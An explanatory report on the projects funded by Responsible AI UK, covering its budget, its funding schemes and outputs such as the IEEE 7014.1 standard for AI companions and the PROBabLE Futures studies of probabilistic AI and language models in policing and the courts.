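# Projects funded by Responsible AI UK: keystone projects, impact accelerators and international partnerships

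## What Responsible AI UK is and how it has spent its money

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is a publicly funded programme, begun on 1 May 2023, that researches how people can design, deploy and govern AI so that it benefits society and does little harm. Its own staff do some of the research, but it passes much of its money on to projects at other universities. The University of Southampton leads the programme, and Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI there, is its chief executive. Queen's University Belfast, Swansea, Glasgow, Nottingham, Cambridge, University College London and King's College London share the work. According to the University of Southampton, the money goes to four areas: building a national network, research, skills training, and work with the public and policymakers.

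The money comes from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research. UKRI pays through its Technology Missions Fund, which covers AI, quantum technologies and engineering biology, and through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of its seven research councils. The councils had each funded work on trustworthy AI before, in a way UKRI called piecemeal. UKRI's call for bids, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, offered one large grant to one leadership team and closed in February 2023. UKRI suggested spending about a third of the grant on the team and its planned research, a third on further research by the same consortium, and a third on a fund that outsiders could compete for.

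### From £31 million to £35 million

Ministers announced the grant on 14 June 2023, and the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* puts the Southampton consortium's share at £31 million. The call had offered only £25 million, but the difference is probably due to accounting. UKRI pays 80% of a project's full economic cost, which includes overheads and academics' time, and the universities pay the rest. £25 million is 80% of £31.25 million, so the £31 million appears to be the full cost rather than the amount UKRI pays.

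In May 2024 UKRI committed another £4 million, and RAi UK has since given its budget as £35 million. The new figure equals the earlier £31 million plus the £4 million, though this sum may mix the two kinds of accounting. That possibility makes shares of the budget hard to work out, because UKRI set the size of the largest awards at the 80% rate. Sources also differ on the length of the programme. King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* gives it as five years, and UKRI's May 2024 announcement gives it as four. Under the terms of the call, the grant runs for four years and eleven months, to 31 March 2028.

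### Consultation and calls

RAi UK spent its first months asking people what it should fund. It held town halls in London (26 June 2023), Belfast (11 September), Glasgow (25 September) and Cardiff (11 October). RAi UK's *Vision to Reality*, the annual report for 2023–24, puts the whole consultation at four town halls and 22 roundtables, with people from universities, industry, charities and government. Feedback from RAi UK's own strategy group went into the mix as well. Out of this came three themes for the keystone projects, the large consortia that were to take most of the project money:

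- **Organisations and economies.** Which principles of responsible AI suit a given sector, such as healthcare or the justice system, well enough that staff and customers can rely on the result?
- **Harms and benefits.** What has to be in place for AI to benefit people while harms stay low? The theme takes in privacy, bias, labour rights and sustainability, and asks for ways to validate and audit AI systems.
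- **Law and regulation across borders.** Which approaches give users fairness and accountability, and give international commerce some certainty?

Applicants had to address only one of these broad questions. UKRI's call, *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*, notes more specifically that people have few established routes to redress when a public service automates a decision about them, and that short- and medium-term risks remained unresolved while the government was drawing attention to longer-term AI safety.

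RAi UK credits the consultation with shaping its funding calls in general. The dates support this claim for the keystone projects, but much less for the two earlier schemes. The call for impact accelerators, which put existing research to use, opened on 7 July 2023, and the call for international partnerships opened on 31 July. Only the London town hall had taken place by then. The keystone call opened on 30 November, after all four town halls.

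The competition was fast and rather strict. Teams had until 15 December 2023 to register an interest and heard by 5 January 2024 whether they could apply in full. Each university could submit only one full application, and winning projects had to start by 1 May. Winners had to reserve a fifth of their money and researchers' time for joint work to be agreed later. They also had to keep each year's spending within 5% of their plan, probably because UKRI had fixed the parent grant's budget year by year.

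### The awards

| Scheme | Projects | Total | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact accelerators | 7 | £1.8 million | 1 December 2023 |
| International partnerships | 11 | £300,000 for the first round | 1 February 2024 |
| Satellite projects | 2 | £1.4 million (£750,000 and £650,000) | 1 April 2024 |
| Keystone projects | 3 | £10.5 million | 1 May 2024 |
| Skills projects | 6 | No figure found | 1 September 2024 |
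| Enterprise fellowships | 3 | Over £300,000 | 2025 |
| Collaboration grants | 11 | Close to £200,000 | Early 2026 |

The accelerator and partnership sums come from the University of Southampton's statement *How are Responsible AI UK connecting the AI ecosystem* (6 December 2023). Accelerator awards averaged about £257,000. The three keystone projects got about £3.5 million each, the most the call allowed, and together got £500,000 more than the £10 million the call had set aside. PROBabLE Futures is on policing and the courts, AdSoLve is on large language models in medicine and law, and PHAWM is on audits of AI by people who are not AI experts.

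UKRI presented the keystones and the satellites as one package in May 2024. The University of Glasgow's *UofG lends support to UK projects* (2024), dated 8 May, places the announcement at the CogX conference in Los Angeles. The figure in the title of UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* is rounded up from £11.9 million, made up of £10.5 million for the keystones and £750,000 and £650,000 for the satellites. The extra £4 million from UKRI overlaps with this package because it paid for the satellites. UKRI said the £4 million would also support the keystones, but it did not break down the £2.6 million left after the satellites, and it said the keystones' £10.5 million came from the original 2023 grant.

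UKRI also named financial services as one of three sectors that the keystones would cover, along with law enforcement and health and social care. None of the three keystone projects appears to have worked on financial services. AdSoLve's cases are medical and legal, PROBabLE Futures covers only criminal justice, and PHAWM chose health, media content, cultural heritage and collaborative content generation. In its second annual report, RAi UK (2025) dropped financial services from its description of the keystones and listed cultural heritage, media content, the legal profession and education instead. RAi UK's website still had the older wording in 2026.

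Published figures differ on how much RAi UK has given out in total. UKRI put the total at £13 million in May 2024. The annual report for 2023–24 gives three other figures: £14.6 million distributed in the first year, "over £15m" in the chief executive's foreword, and "over £17 million" in the programme summary.

The two lowest figures can be reconciled if the £14.6 million covers all 23 projects of the first four schemes. Subtracting the satellites, which UKRI paid for separately, leaves £13.2 million, close to what UKRI reported in May. Subtracting the keystones and accelerators as well leaves £0.9 million for the eleven partnerships, or roughly £80,000 each. This is only an inference, but it is the best available estimate of what the partnerships finally received.

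The higher figures are harder to explain. King's College London's *RAi UK webinar series* cites £15 million alongside "over 29 live projects", which fits the first 23 plus the six skills projects. The £17 million may include research by RAi UK's own staff, but we can't check this without a breakdown. RAi UK was still quoting "over £17 million" in January 2026, after adding about half a million pounds in fellowships and collaboration grants, so the figure is a poor guide to current spending.

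RAi UK counted more than 370 applications for the schemes that produced the 23 projects, or about sixteen for each award. It did not break this figure down by scheme, and its timeline shows no open call for the two satellites. It is also unclear whether the figure includes keystone teams that only registered an interest. The winning teams drew researchers from 28 UK universities and worked with more than 150 partner organisations outside academia.

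### Later schemes

The later awards are much smaller, and more of them go to teaching, start-ups and short collaborations. RAi UK opened a call for skills projects on 15 April 2024, and the six winners made free teaching material. Francine Ryan's team at the Open University built eight online courses on generative AI and the law, which RAi UK credits with more than 56,000 course views, though views don't measure what people learned. Judy Robertson's team at the University of Edinburgh worked with teachers on an AI literacy handbook, and copies went to every secondary school in Scotland in August 2025. The other four projects involved school librarians and pupils, art and design teachers, young refugees who encounter AI-generated misinformation, and a picture book and large group game about AI.

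The enterprise fellowships help academics turn research into companies. RAi UK's *Responsible Ai UK Awards over £300,000 to Enterprise Fellows* lists three fellowships of 12 to 18 months, which include mentoring in collaboration with the Royal Academy of Engineering. Zoe Kourtzi at Cambridge is developing a tool that predicts dementia early. Lars Kunze at the University of the West of England is building software that reads the event logs of autonomous machines to explain accidents and warn of new ones. David Elizondo at De Montfort University is working on image analysis that spots damaged bananas, to cut waste in processing.

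RAi UK's own postdoctoral researchers lead the cornerstone projects, a strand that the first annual report called the Coordinating Keystone. It took shape in June 2024, when 27 researchers met at a workshop to form new teams and design projects, a format EPSRC calls a sandpit. One project, ART-I, surveyed artists and other creative workers about AI and used the answers to commission artworks for an exhibition in Nottingham. The survey's 36 responses were enough to give the artists themes to work from but far too few to show what creative workers in general think. Another project, CulturAI, set out to find ways of prompting AI systems that respect cultural differences.

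On 26 January 2026 RAi UK (2026) announced eleven collaboration grants, averaging about £18,000, in four areas: AI engineering, AI skills, sustainability, and the costs and benefits of deployment. Allysa Czerwinsky's team at the University of Manchester is studying extremist images and video, and AI tools for moderating them, as synthetic material spreads quickly online. The team plans to recommend ways for policymakers and platforms to limit the harm while protecting legitimate expression. Sascha Ott's team at Warwick is working with two NHS trusts to test software that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. Miriam Fernandez's project at the Open University examines how AI affects the gender pay gap.

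Sums this small pay for a few months of work at most. Ulster University, for example, lists its part in a project with Birmingham City University and Tallinn University of Technology, apparently one of these, as running from 1 January to 31 March 2026. The entry carries the title of Southampton's whole grant. Individual awards are hard to follow in public records because UKRI makes one grant to Southampton, which passes parts of it on by contract. The collaboration terms of RAi UK (2025) let both Southampton and EPSRC audit an awardee's accounts, and rule out spending on equipment of any value.

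### Results so far, and what follows the grant

RAi UK's fullest count of its results, in its 2025 annual report, dates from August 2025. It lists 157 publications, 103 collaborations and partnerships, 432 engagement activities, 36 influences on policy and £1.9 million of further funding. The figures come from Researchfish, an online system where grant holders tell their funders what their research has led to. Nobody outside the projects grades the entries. The 36 influences on policy are not all policy changes, because the category includes anything from evidence sent to a committee to a change in official guidance.

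In the same annual report, Ramchurn estimates that RAi UK has secured "at least £3 million" in follow-on funding, over £1 million more than the Researchfish figure of £1.9 million. The estimate may be more recent, and it covers "other research grants and activities", which sounds broader than what grant holders enter in Researchfish. RAi UK itemises neither figure, but the £1.9 million is safer to quote because it is based on reports from individual projects.

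No later count or independent evaluation of the programme seems to be public. UKRI's original terms provided for a review in the second year to settle plans for the last three, but neither UKRI nor RAi UK appears to have published its outcome. No decision has been announced on funding after March 2028, when the parent grant ends and the keystone projects reach their 47-month limit. WiredGov reported that UKRI's AI strategy of February 2026 includes "championing responsible and trustworthy AI" among its six priorities, which could cover a successor programme but commits no money to one.

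## The smaller awards of 2023 and 2024: impact accelerators, international partnerships and satellite projects

The impact accelerators funded work to turn existing research into standards, toolkits or training courses. The international partnerships funded workshops, visits and other joint work with research organisations abroad. The two satellite projects were new studies, one of public attitudes to AI and one of AI and productivity.

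The partnership call ran in three rounds, so that teams with a project ready could apply at once and others had time to develop one. RAi UK received 78 bids from more than 40 universities and other organisations, with possible partners in 45 countries, and funded about one in seven. RAi UK wanted links between whole research centres that would last beyond the grant.

The table covers all of these projects except AIPAS, the seventh accelerator, which is about policing. The names of leads and partners come from RAi UK's accelerator page and its *International Partnerships*. "Planned" marks a product that RAi UK has described only as an aim.

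| Scheme | Project | Lead university | Main partner or country | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | AEGIS | Bangor | IEEE; Japan | Recommended practice for AI companions |
| Accelerator | AI Equality by Design | Birmingham | Equinet | Proposals for EU AI standards |
| Accelerator | SAGE-RAI | Open University | Open Data Institute | Open-source AI tutor |
| Accelerator | RAISE | Nottingham | Trilateral Research | Generative AI guidelines for small firms |
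| Accelerator | RAKE | Oxford | Kainos | Workplace trial of responsible innovation cards |
| Accelerator | Amplify | Swansea | India, South Africa | Speech toolkit for neglected languages |
| Partnership | DOMINOS | York | Canada | Software that checks rules for conflicts |
| Partnership | RAI4MH | Southampton | US | Test framework for mental health models (planned) |
| Partnership | MusicRAI | University of the Arts London | Steinberg, Germany | Online guide to music generation models |
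| Partnership | FATES of Africa | Southampton | South Africa, Sweden, Kenya | Toolkit for online learning |
| Partnership | Robot Autonomy in Public | Nottingham | Sweden | Video studies of robots in the street |
| Partnership | Transparency Regulation Toolkits | Bristol | Belgium | Legal toolkits for small firms |
| Partnership | AI Regulation in Safety-Critical Systems | Southampton | US, Australia | Case studies of gaps in regulation |
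| Partnership | AI for Electoral Oversight | Sussex | US | Software to classify campaign spending (planned) |
| Partnership | Ethical AI for Healthcare | King's College London | Catalonia | Tested model of the human role (planned) |
| Partnership | Responsible AI in Developing Countries | University College London | Chile | Policy paper (planned) |
| Partnership | TAS Hub / Good Systems | Nottingham | US | Workshops and a residency |
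| Satellite | Public Voices in AI | Sheffield | UK community groups | Guide to public participation |
| Satellite | Economic Landscape Analysis | Cambridge | Productivity Institute | Database of AI use by sector (planned) |

### Writing standards

AEGIS, led by Andrew McStay at Bangor University, dealt with emulated empathy, in which software detects how a person feels and responds as though it understood. RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) credits the project with the completion and publication of IEEE 7014, an ethical standard for such systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body.

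The dates suggest a smaller role. According to IEEE's *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), work on the standard was authorised in June 2019, more than four years before AEGIS began. IEEE's board approved the text in May 2024, less than six months into the project. Ben Bland, who later became one of the leads of AEGIS, chaired the working group. McStay did contribute, though, and is listed as a contributor to Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), the working group's account of its first two years.

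IEEE 7014 applies to systems that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions and other mental states. IEEE says the standard is meant to give designers practical guidance that protects users from bias, abuse and exploitation. The drafters did not want to impose a single set of ethics on every product, but they also worried, according to Technology and Society, that loose guidance would let companies look ethical without changing anything. They settled on a mix of requirements and tools that developers use to assess their own products.

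AEGIS itself set out to write an extension, IEEE 7014.1, for general-purpose AI sold as a companion, assistant or "co-pilot". McStay chaired the group that wrote it, and the board approved it on 12 February 2026, according to IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026). About 70 people from many countries took part. The team held workshops in Tokyo in June 2024, hoping that the UK and EU could learn from Japan's long experience of social robots.

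The document makes 29 recommendations, which run from a product's first concept to its retirement. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, a summary from McStay's own research group, gives the main ones:

- Tell people that they are dealing with a machine, and do not deceptively imitate real people.
- Do not use flattery, manipulation or emotional dependence to keep people on an app.
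- Build in protection for children and vulnerable users from the start.
- Treat signals about a person's emotions as intimate data.
- Do not overstate what the system understands, and back up claims about it with evidence.

It also covers "ghostbots", which imitate the dead, and the handling of mental health crises. Laffer, in *Automating Empathy, Globalising International Standards*, calls it soft law, meaning guidance without legal force. The chair, McStay (2025), does not treat voluntary standards as enough and argues in *Emulated Empathy* for combining them with regulation.

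Still, IEEE 7014.1 is the firmest result from the accelerators described here, because an outside body balloted and issued it and its link to the grant is clear. Emotional AI Lab recommends that courts and regulators use it as a benchmark and that companies audit against it, but names no company that has changed a product because of it.

AI Equality by Design worked on standards with more legal weight. The EU AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves the technical detail to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A standard that handled discrimination badly could therefore let a discriminatory system pass as compliant.

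Karen Yeung's team at the University of Birmingham joined the drafting on behalf of Equinet, the network of European public bodies that promote equality and combat discrimination. The team argued for "equality by design, deliberation and oversight". Deliberation and oversight matter because discrimination law often depends on whether a disadvantage was justified, and no numerical test of a model's outputs can settle that alone, so somebody has to weigh the reasons and somebody else has to be able to check the decision.

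RAi UK says the team secured provisions reflecting these principles in four areas of the drafting: risk management, providers' quality management, the trustworthiness of high-risk systems, and data governance. It quotes none of the wording, so the strength of the provisions is hard to judge. A duty to consult affected groups, for instance, would be much stronger than a note recommending it. RAi UK also called the influence conditional, since the drafting was still going on in late 2025 and the provisions would matter only if they were kept in the published standards.

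The project also had a British part, which RAi UK describes as a survey of how well UK technology firms understand equality law, with training to fill the gaps. It expected British standards to follow the European ones, so any wording the team obtained would also affect standards in Britain.

### A tutor, a rule checker and mental health models

SAGE-RAI, led by John Domingue at the Open University, investigated whether generative AI could give large numbers of students something like a personal tutor. The team was inspired by a 1984 study in which the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported large gains from one-to-one teaching.

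A language model on its own may give a student a fluent but wrong answer. SAGE-RAI's tutor uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the course material for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes its reply from those passages. The team also used a version that searches a knowledge graph, a map of the ideas in a course and the links between them. This can help when an answer depends on points from several lessons.

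Retrieval reduces fabrication but does not eliminate it, because the search can return the wrong passage or the model can misinterpret the passage it is given. The project's guidance therefore recommends that people audit the output and that teachers tell students which materials AI has produced.

The first trials were due in September 2024, with learners at the Open Data Institute, a non-profit that teaches people to work with data. RAi UK says that the team compared AI-guided learning with traditional methods and measured the benefits. It does not report the number of learners, their scores or the size of any effect, so its account does not show whether students learned more with the tutor.

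The evidence that people have taken up the software is better. According to RAi UK, developers have built parts of the platform into open-source libraries such as embed-js, which other programmers use to make retrieval systems. The Open University and the Open Data Institute have adopted the work too, though both helped to run the project. The institute also won outside funding, with Mexican authorities, to apply the project's framework to an AI tool for visitors to the 2026 World Cup. RAi UK reported this before the tournament, so its account doesn't show whether the tool was used.

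DOMINOS, a partnership between York and Toronto led by Radu Calinescu, worked on machines that have to follow rules of conduct despite disruptions such as user mistakes, changes in a room or attacks on the system. The rules are social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. People usually write them in ordinary language, which makes contradictions easy to miss.

An engineer makes such a rule checkable by stating what triggers it, what the machine must then do, often by what deadline, and what exceptions apply. For example, a robot that looks after someone at home might have a rule to call for help within two minutes when the user falls, unless the user is conscious and refuses. A second rule might forbid the robot from ever disclosing anything about the user's health without consent. If a fall knocks the user out, the first rule requires a call for help and the second forbids the call,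 because nobody has consented to the disclosure. Software that holds both rules in logical form can search for situations in which no action satisfies both, and show this one to the engineer, who might then add an exception for emergencies.

The check detects rules that conflict, but it doesn't show whether a consistent set of rules is good, so the team collected rules and cases from the people concerned. According to RAi UK, the cases in the open collection include a medical diagnosis robot, a home assistance system and an environmental protection system.

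RAi UK also credits DOMINOS with a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering. The conference took place in April 2024, about ten weeks after the partnership began, so most of the work behind the paper must predate the partnership. The grant probably contributed more to later work: an annual workshop, an application to robotic breast screening, and a contribution to an IEEE guide on verifying autonomous systems. Calinescu is a founding member of the group writing that guide.

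RAI4MH examined language models for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts, abuse or bullying in people's posts. Rafael Mestre at the University of Southampton led the project with Northeastern University in the United States. It was the portfolio's early work on online harms, two years before the Manchester study of extremist images and video.

If the training data for such a model contains little of the slang or dialect that a group uses, the model may miss a plea for help from someone in that group. It may also misread harmless talk as a threat or a crisis, and bring moderators or the police to somebody who needed neither. A good average score can hide both kinds of bias, so a fair test has to compare errors across groups.

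RAi UK set out plans to evaluate existing models and datasets for bias, share datasets and adapted models, and design a test framework with mental health practitioners. "Multimodal" in the project's full title means that the models may use images or sound as well as text, which adds possible sources of bias. Judging by RAi UK's annual reports, RAI4MH identified a serious problem and a sensible way to study it, but neither report gives an error rate for any model or group, so it is still unclear how biased the models are.

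### Partners as first users

Many of the users that RAi UK names were partners in the projects. Their use is weaker evidence than adoption by outsiders, because they had already agreed to take part, but some partners put in real effort.

In RAKE, for example, Marina Jirotka's team at Oxford spent four months with Kainos, a digital services company, to see whether its delivery managers could fit responsible innovation into ordinary software projects. The managers used a deck of cards, made in an earlier UKRI-funded programme, that prompts a team to think ahead about a product's purpose and the people it affects. After introductory workshops, they tried the cards with clients for eight weeks and reported back weekly, with surveys before and after. Kainos received the findings to help it prototype an addition to its management software. RAi UK concludes that RAKE "proves" that responsible innovation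 helps commercial development, but a trial in one company, with no published comparison of projects run with and without the cards, can't prove that.

For Robot Autonomy in Public, Stuart Reeves at Nottingham and colleagues filmed passers-by dealing with delivery robots in the UK and driverless shuttles in Sweden. Laboratory studies tend to miss such encounters because they recruit people who have agreed to meet a robot. RAi UK says the project influenced regulation, and as proof points to a citation in a policy document from the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute. The institute was the project's partner and is a research body, not a regulator.

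Amplify worked on UnMute, a toolkit that lets people without technical training help build speech systems in their own language. Speech recognition normally learns from many hours of transcribed recordings, which most of the world's languages lack, and some languages have no written form at all. Simon Robinson's team at Swansea had already built UnMute for such languages, and used the grant to improve it with communities in India and South Africa. RAi UK writes of "hundreds of millions" of speakers who can now use speech technology, but it records only a launch in Guwahati, in north-east India, and training for local groups. It gives no count of working systems or of people using them.

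FATES of Africa may be closer to regular use. Nora McIntyre's team at Southampton consulted students in Kenya in person, then teachers, policymakers and others across sub-Saharan Africa online. The resulting toolkit guides makers of online courses through decisions about fairness, transparency and safety, from the first idea to a large launch. The team also planned an offline version for places with poor connections. RAi UK says that Whizz Education, a partner that runs online lessons, could build the findings into its platform, but does not report that the company has done so.

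Other projects produced guidance for small firms, a sensible audience because such firms rarely have a compliance department. RAISE, led by Bernd Stahl at Nottingham, published guidelines in 2024 for small firms that build generative AI into their products. It worked with the company Trilateral Research and sought out firms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. The Bristol and Antwerp team made toolkits on transparency law. RAi UK names no firm that has applied the guidelines or the toolkits.

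MusicRAI addressed music generators' bias towards Western classical and pop music, which dominates their training data. Nick Bryan-Kinns's team at the University of the Arts London drew over 100 people to its main workshop, paid for three small artistic projects in neglected genres and published an online guide to music generation models. RAi UK says the team's policy brief "directly informed regulatory strategy", but does not name the regulator or the strategy.

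The remaining partnerships mostly brought people together. At a residency in Derbyshire in July 2024, 15 participants proposed projects on unequal access to health technology. The residency was part of an exchange between the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub and the University of Texas. The safety-critical project went further and categorised the technical and regulatory gaps in its aerospace, maritime and communications cases. The elections project planned to adapt a tool for regulators elsewhere. The tool, which was being designed for the UK's Electoral Commission, would sort campaign spending automatically. If the commission uses it, this could become one of the more useful partnerships.

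### Public attitudes and productivity

Public Voices in AI, led by Helen Kennedy and Ros Williams at the University of Sheffield, studied whose views shape AI and how more people could have a say. It used several methods to answer different questions about public trust.

The team reviewed more than 300 studies of public attitudes from around the world to see who the research includes and leaves out. Such a review can show that polls repeatedly miss certain groups, but it can't easily produce a single figure for trust because the questions and populations differ between studies. The team also surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers in various countries about public involvement in their work. The answers show how researchers regard the public, which may explain why consultation is rare.

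The project planned a large survey of public attitudes. Researchers can use a well-chosen national sample to estimate how many people are comfortable with a given use of AI, and can repeat the survey to see whether that number is changing. RAi UK confirms that the project generated new data on attitudes but reports no percentages. Surveys are poor tools for learning why people distrust a system or what would change their minds.

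The community studies in Belfast, Southampton and the London borough of Lambeth were better suited to that. The project employed community researchers and focused on minority and excluded groups. Such studies can uncover reasons that a questionnaire would not have asked about, but they cannot show how common those reasons are nationally.

Four projects led by or working with under-represented groups shared a fund of up to £195,000, an average of at most about £49,000 each. The Workers' Observatory and the Migrants' Rights Network both took part. The people affected could help choose the research questions, which makes the findings more relevant to them but harder to compare with other research.

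The team used this work to produce a database of evidence, a collection of examples, and a framework with a workbook for organisations that want to involve the public. The framework sets out forms of participation that give people different amounts of power, and the time and money each requires. RAi UK says this should discourage token consultation, but does not report that any organisation has used the workbook.

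The other satellite, led by the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle, asked how responsible AI could raise productivity, and how economic considerations should shape responsible AI. Its starting hypothesis was that the UK has most to gain from trustworthy AI. The team set out to map the use of AI across the economy in an open database, and to study policing and social care in more detail, including what encourages organisations to use AI tools or deters them. RAi UK says the sector analysis has taken place, but gives no findings on productivity. A map of which sectors use AI would not test the hypothesis. Testing it would require comparing otherwise similar organisations that use AI more and less responsibly, with an agreed way to judge how responsibly each one uses it.

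## Policing and the courts: PROBabLE Futures and AIPAS

Sheffield Hallam University led AIPAS, the seventh impact accelerator, which aimed to help police forces account for the AI they use. The team consulted experts and the public, settled on 12 principles of accountability, and made a tool for forces to check their use of AI against them. Five forces were reportedly reviewing the tool in 2025, but none appears to have announced adopting it. Any assessment is also limited by what a force knows about its own systems, particularly how often they are wrong.

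PROBabLE Futures, the keystone project on policing and the courts, studies that kind of error. Northumbria University leads it, with Glasgow, Northampton, Leicester, Newcastle and Cambridge. PROBabLE Futures gives its award as £3.4 million. Its researchers elsewhere give a figure of £4.2 million, which is probably the full cost. According to Northumbria University's *PROBabLE Futures*, the project draws on expertise from the Home Office, the National Police Chiefs' Council, the legal charity JUSTICE and Microsoft, among others. It also advises some of these organisations.

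### How an uncertain match becomes a fact

Probabilistic AI gives a likelihood or a best guess, such as a face match or a risk score. The project's researchers worry mainly that people at one stage of the justice system will treat a guess from an earlier stage as established fact.

In an example with invented figures, cameras scan 10,000 people in a city centre, five of whom are on a police watchlist. The system finds 90% of the people on the watchlist and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. On average, that gives 4.5 true alerts (90% of 5) and about 10 false ones (0.1% of 9,995). About 31% of alerts are therefore correct (4.5 of 14.5), although the system correctly ignores 99.9% of people who are not on the watchlist.

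The answer depends heavily on how many people in the crowd are wanted. If 50 of the 10,000 were wanted, the same system would give 45 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so about 82% of alerts would be right. A force can't tell how far to trust an alert from the system's error rates alone.

Suppose one of the false alerts names a man with a burglary record who is at home across town. Normally an officer would stop the passer-by, check his identity and end the matter. But the passer-by disappears into the crowd, and the officer logs a sighting of the wanted man without noting the 31%. An analyst later finds that the sighting puts the man near a break-in that evening. A language model then drafts a case summary that presents the sighting like any other fact. Nobody has lied, but the summary omits the odds that the match was right. The prosecutor decides there is enough evidence to charge him.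 His lawyer reads the same summary and advises him to plead guilty, so no court ever examines the match.

### Mapping the tools

To find out how common such chains could be, the project first had to learn which tools the justice system uses. In *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025) identified 58 tools, counting only those that learn from data. They searched the websites of police bodies, government, universities and vendors, and carried out 16 interviews, with three follow-ups. A tool can appear at more than one stage.

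| Stage | Tools found | Of these, deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Community policing and offender management | 44 | 14 |
| Intelligence | 37 | 11 |
| Investigation | 43 | 12 |
| Charging decision or alternative | 2 | 0 |
| Trial or guilty plea | 1 | 0 |
| Sentencing | 0 | 0 |
| Prison and parole | 6 | 2 |
| Probation | 6 | 2 |

Outside companies supplied 57% of the tools, and police or other public bodies built 22% themselves. In the early stages the tools mostly recognise faces, predict where crime will happen or handle emergency calls. In prisons and probation they mostly predict risk.

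Taka and colleagues suggest that the low numbers near the courtroom may reflect greater caution. The sample could also explain them, because nine of the 16 interviewees were police officers and only two were legal practitioners, so the team was more likely to hear about tools in police stations than in courts. The nine officers came from only seven of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales, and some of the people the team approached refused or didn't answer, so the real number of tools is probably higher at every stage.

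The map also classifies each tool by its input, its output and what happens in between. "Analysis" recognises or converts something, as when software turns speech into text. "Synthesis" combines data to predict or profile, and "generation" writes or draws something new. This makes it easy to see where one tool's output could become another's input. For example, one tool might pick out hate speech topics from a person's messages, and a second might use those topics to build an offender profile, which would then include any mistakes the first had made.

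By June 2026 the count had reached 70. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) lists 27 of these as in live use and around 34 as at trial or pilot stage. *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, counts 28 that can generate content, or 40% of the list, up from 26% in the earlier version. Some of the increase may come from better searching, but it fits the strong interest in language models that Taka and colleagues found in their interviews.

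*The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement*, the report by Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues published with the new map, draws on interviews with police, prosecutors, barristers, officials, oversight bodies and technology firms. It found AI valuable for uses including transcription, redaction and crime analysis, where forces had chosen a tool for a clear problem and tested it well. It is much less positive about the usual safeguard, a "human in the loop" who reviews the AI's output, because this role often exists in name only.

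Better tools may make the review worse. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every thousandth transcript, rather than every tenth, may stop reading carefully and miss the rare error. Linking tools adds to the danger. If three tools are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. The report's 26 recommendations include public registers of AI tools, independent national testing beyond facial recognition, and research into linked systems.

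### Language models and the case file

Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, looked at large language models (LLMs) in more detail. They listed 15 police tasks that LLMs could take on within five years, some of them already on trial. The tasks include:

- answering officers' questions about policy;
- summarising reports and video;
- transcribing and translating interviews;
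- drafting witness statements;
- filling in domestic abuse risk assessments;
- writing the case summary that goes to the prosecutor.

They then identified 17 risks and gave 42 examples of how these could affect a case. Seven of the risks concern what a tool produces, three concern what people put into it, two concern how to test it, and five concern how suppliers and police forces build, update and link tools.

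In each example they asked whether a case might wrongly go forward or wrongly stop. An invented detail can cause either error. It may make a weak case look strong enough to charge. In a strong case, the defence may find it and use it to cast doubt on an honest witness.

Hertfordshire Constabulary encountered this problem in a trial of ADA, a tool that drafts witness statements from interviews. One draft described a woman as having "average height and brown hair", though nobody had described her in the interview. Even after officers correct such a mistake, the prosecution has to list the earlier draft among its unused material, where the defence can find it. Hertfordshire's officers had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement, which made more work for them and for the Crown Prosecution Service, even if the tool saved time at the interview.

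Other risks come from LLM features that are helpful in other settings. A filter that removes swearing may delete the words that prove an offence. Police officers' statements about the same incident are often formulaic already, and a model that polishes them may make them nearly identical, which lets a defence barrister suggest collusion. A model may also tone down the emotion in a victim's account or misread dialect, so that the witness later seems to contradict the written statement.

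Errors are most worrying in cases settled by a guilty plea, which make up 73% of magistrates' court cases and 61% of Crown Court cases. These cases have no trial, so the judge or magistrates may rely on the written case summary when they pass sentence. An error that began in a witness statement could go unchallenged and make the sentence too harsh or too lenient. The same error could later affect the prisoner's risk assessment and chances of parole.

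Calder and colleagues also cite a mistake by West Midlands Police, whose inaccurate intelligence contributed to a decision to ban fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match in 2025. The chief constable later told MPs that an erroneous result about a match between West Ham and Maccabi had come from Microsoft's Copilot. The force had thought it came from a Google search. People had accepted an AI's output as fact and lost track of the AI's part in it.

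These examples show how errors could spread, but most of the 42 are plausible scenarios, and Calder and colleagues did not measure how often errors spread. They also acknowledge that they paid little attention to benefits, though one of their examples describes one. If police have so much video that searching it by hand would take weeks, a tool that finds only some of the relevant frames may be better than no search at all.

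They expect codes of practice to deal with many of the engineering risks, such as a failure to record which version of a tool an officer used. Omissions, inventions and sensitivity to the wording of a prompt will become rarer but never disappear. Testing is also hard, because there is no single correct summary of an interview to compare with a model's answer. In November 2025 the project held a day-and-a-half workshop on this problem with the police chiefs' council, the Home Office and others. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the workshop, which included a hackathon where participants tried real systems.

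### Mock trials and a checklist

The project is also staging two mock jury trials to see how lawyers and jurors handle AI evidence. Northumbria University's *Pathbreaking mock trials to test how AI evidence affects justice* describes plans that cover Scotland as well as England and Wales. The project has announced that it held the first, but does not appear to have published the results. Two trials can show where explanations fail or which questions go unasked, but they are too few to measure how much AI evidence changes verdicts.

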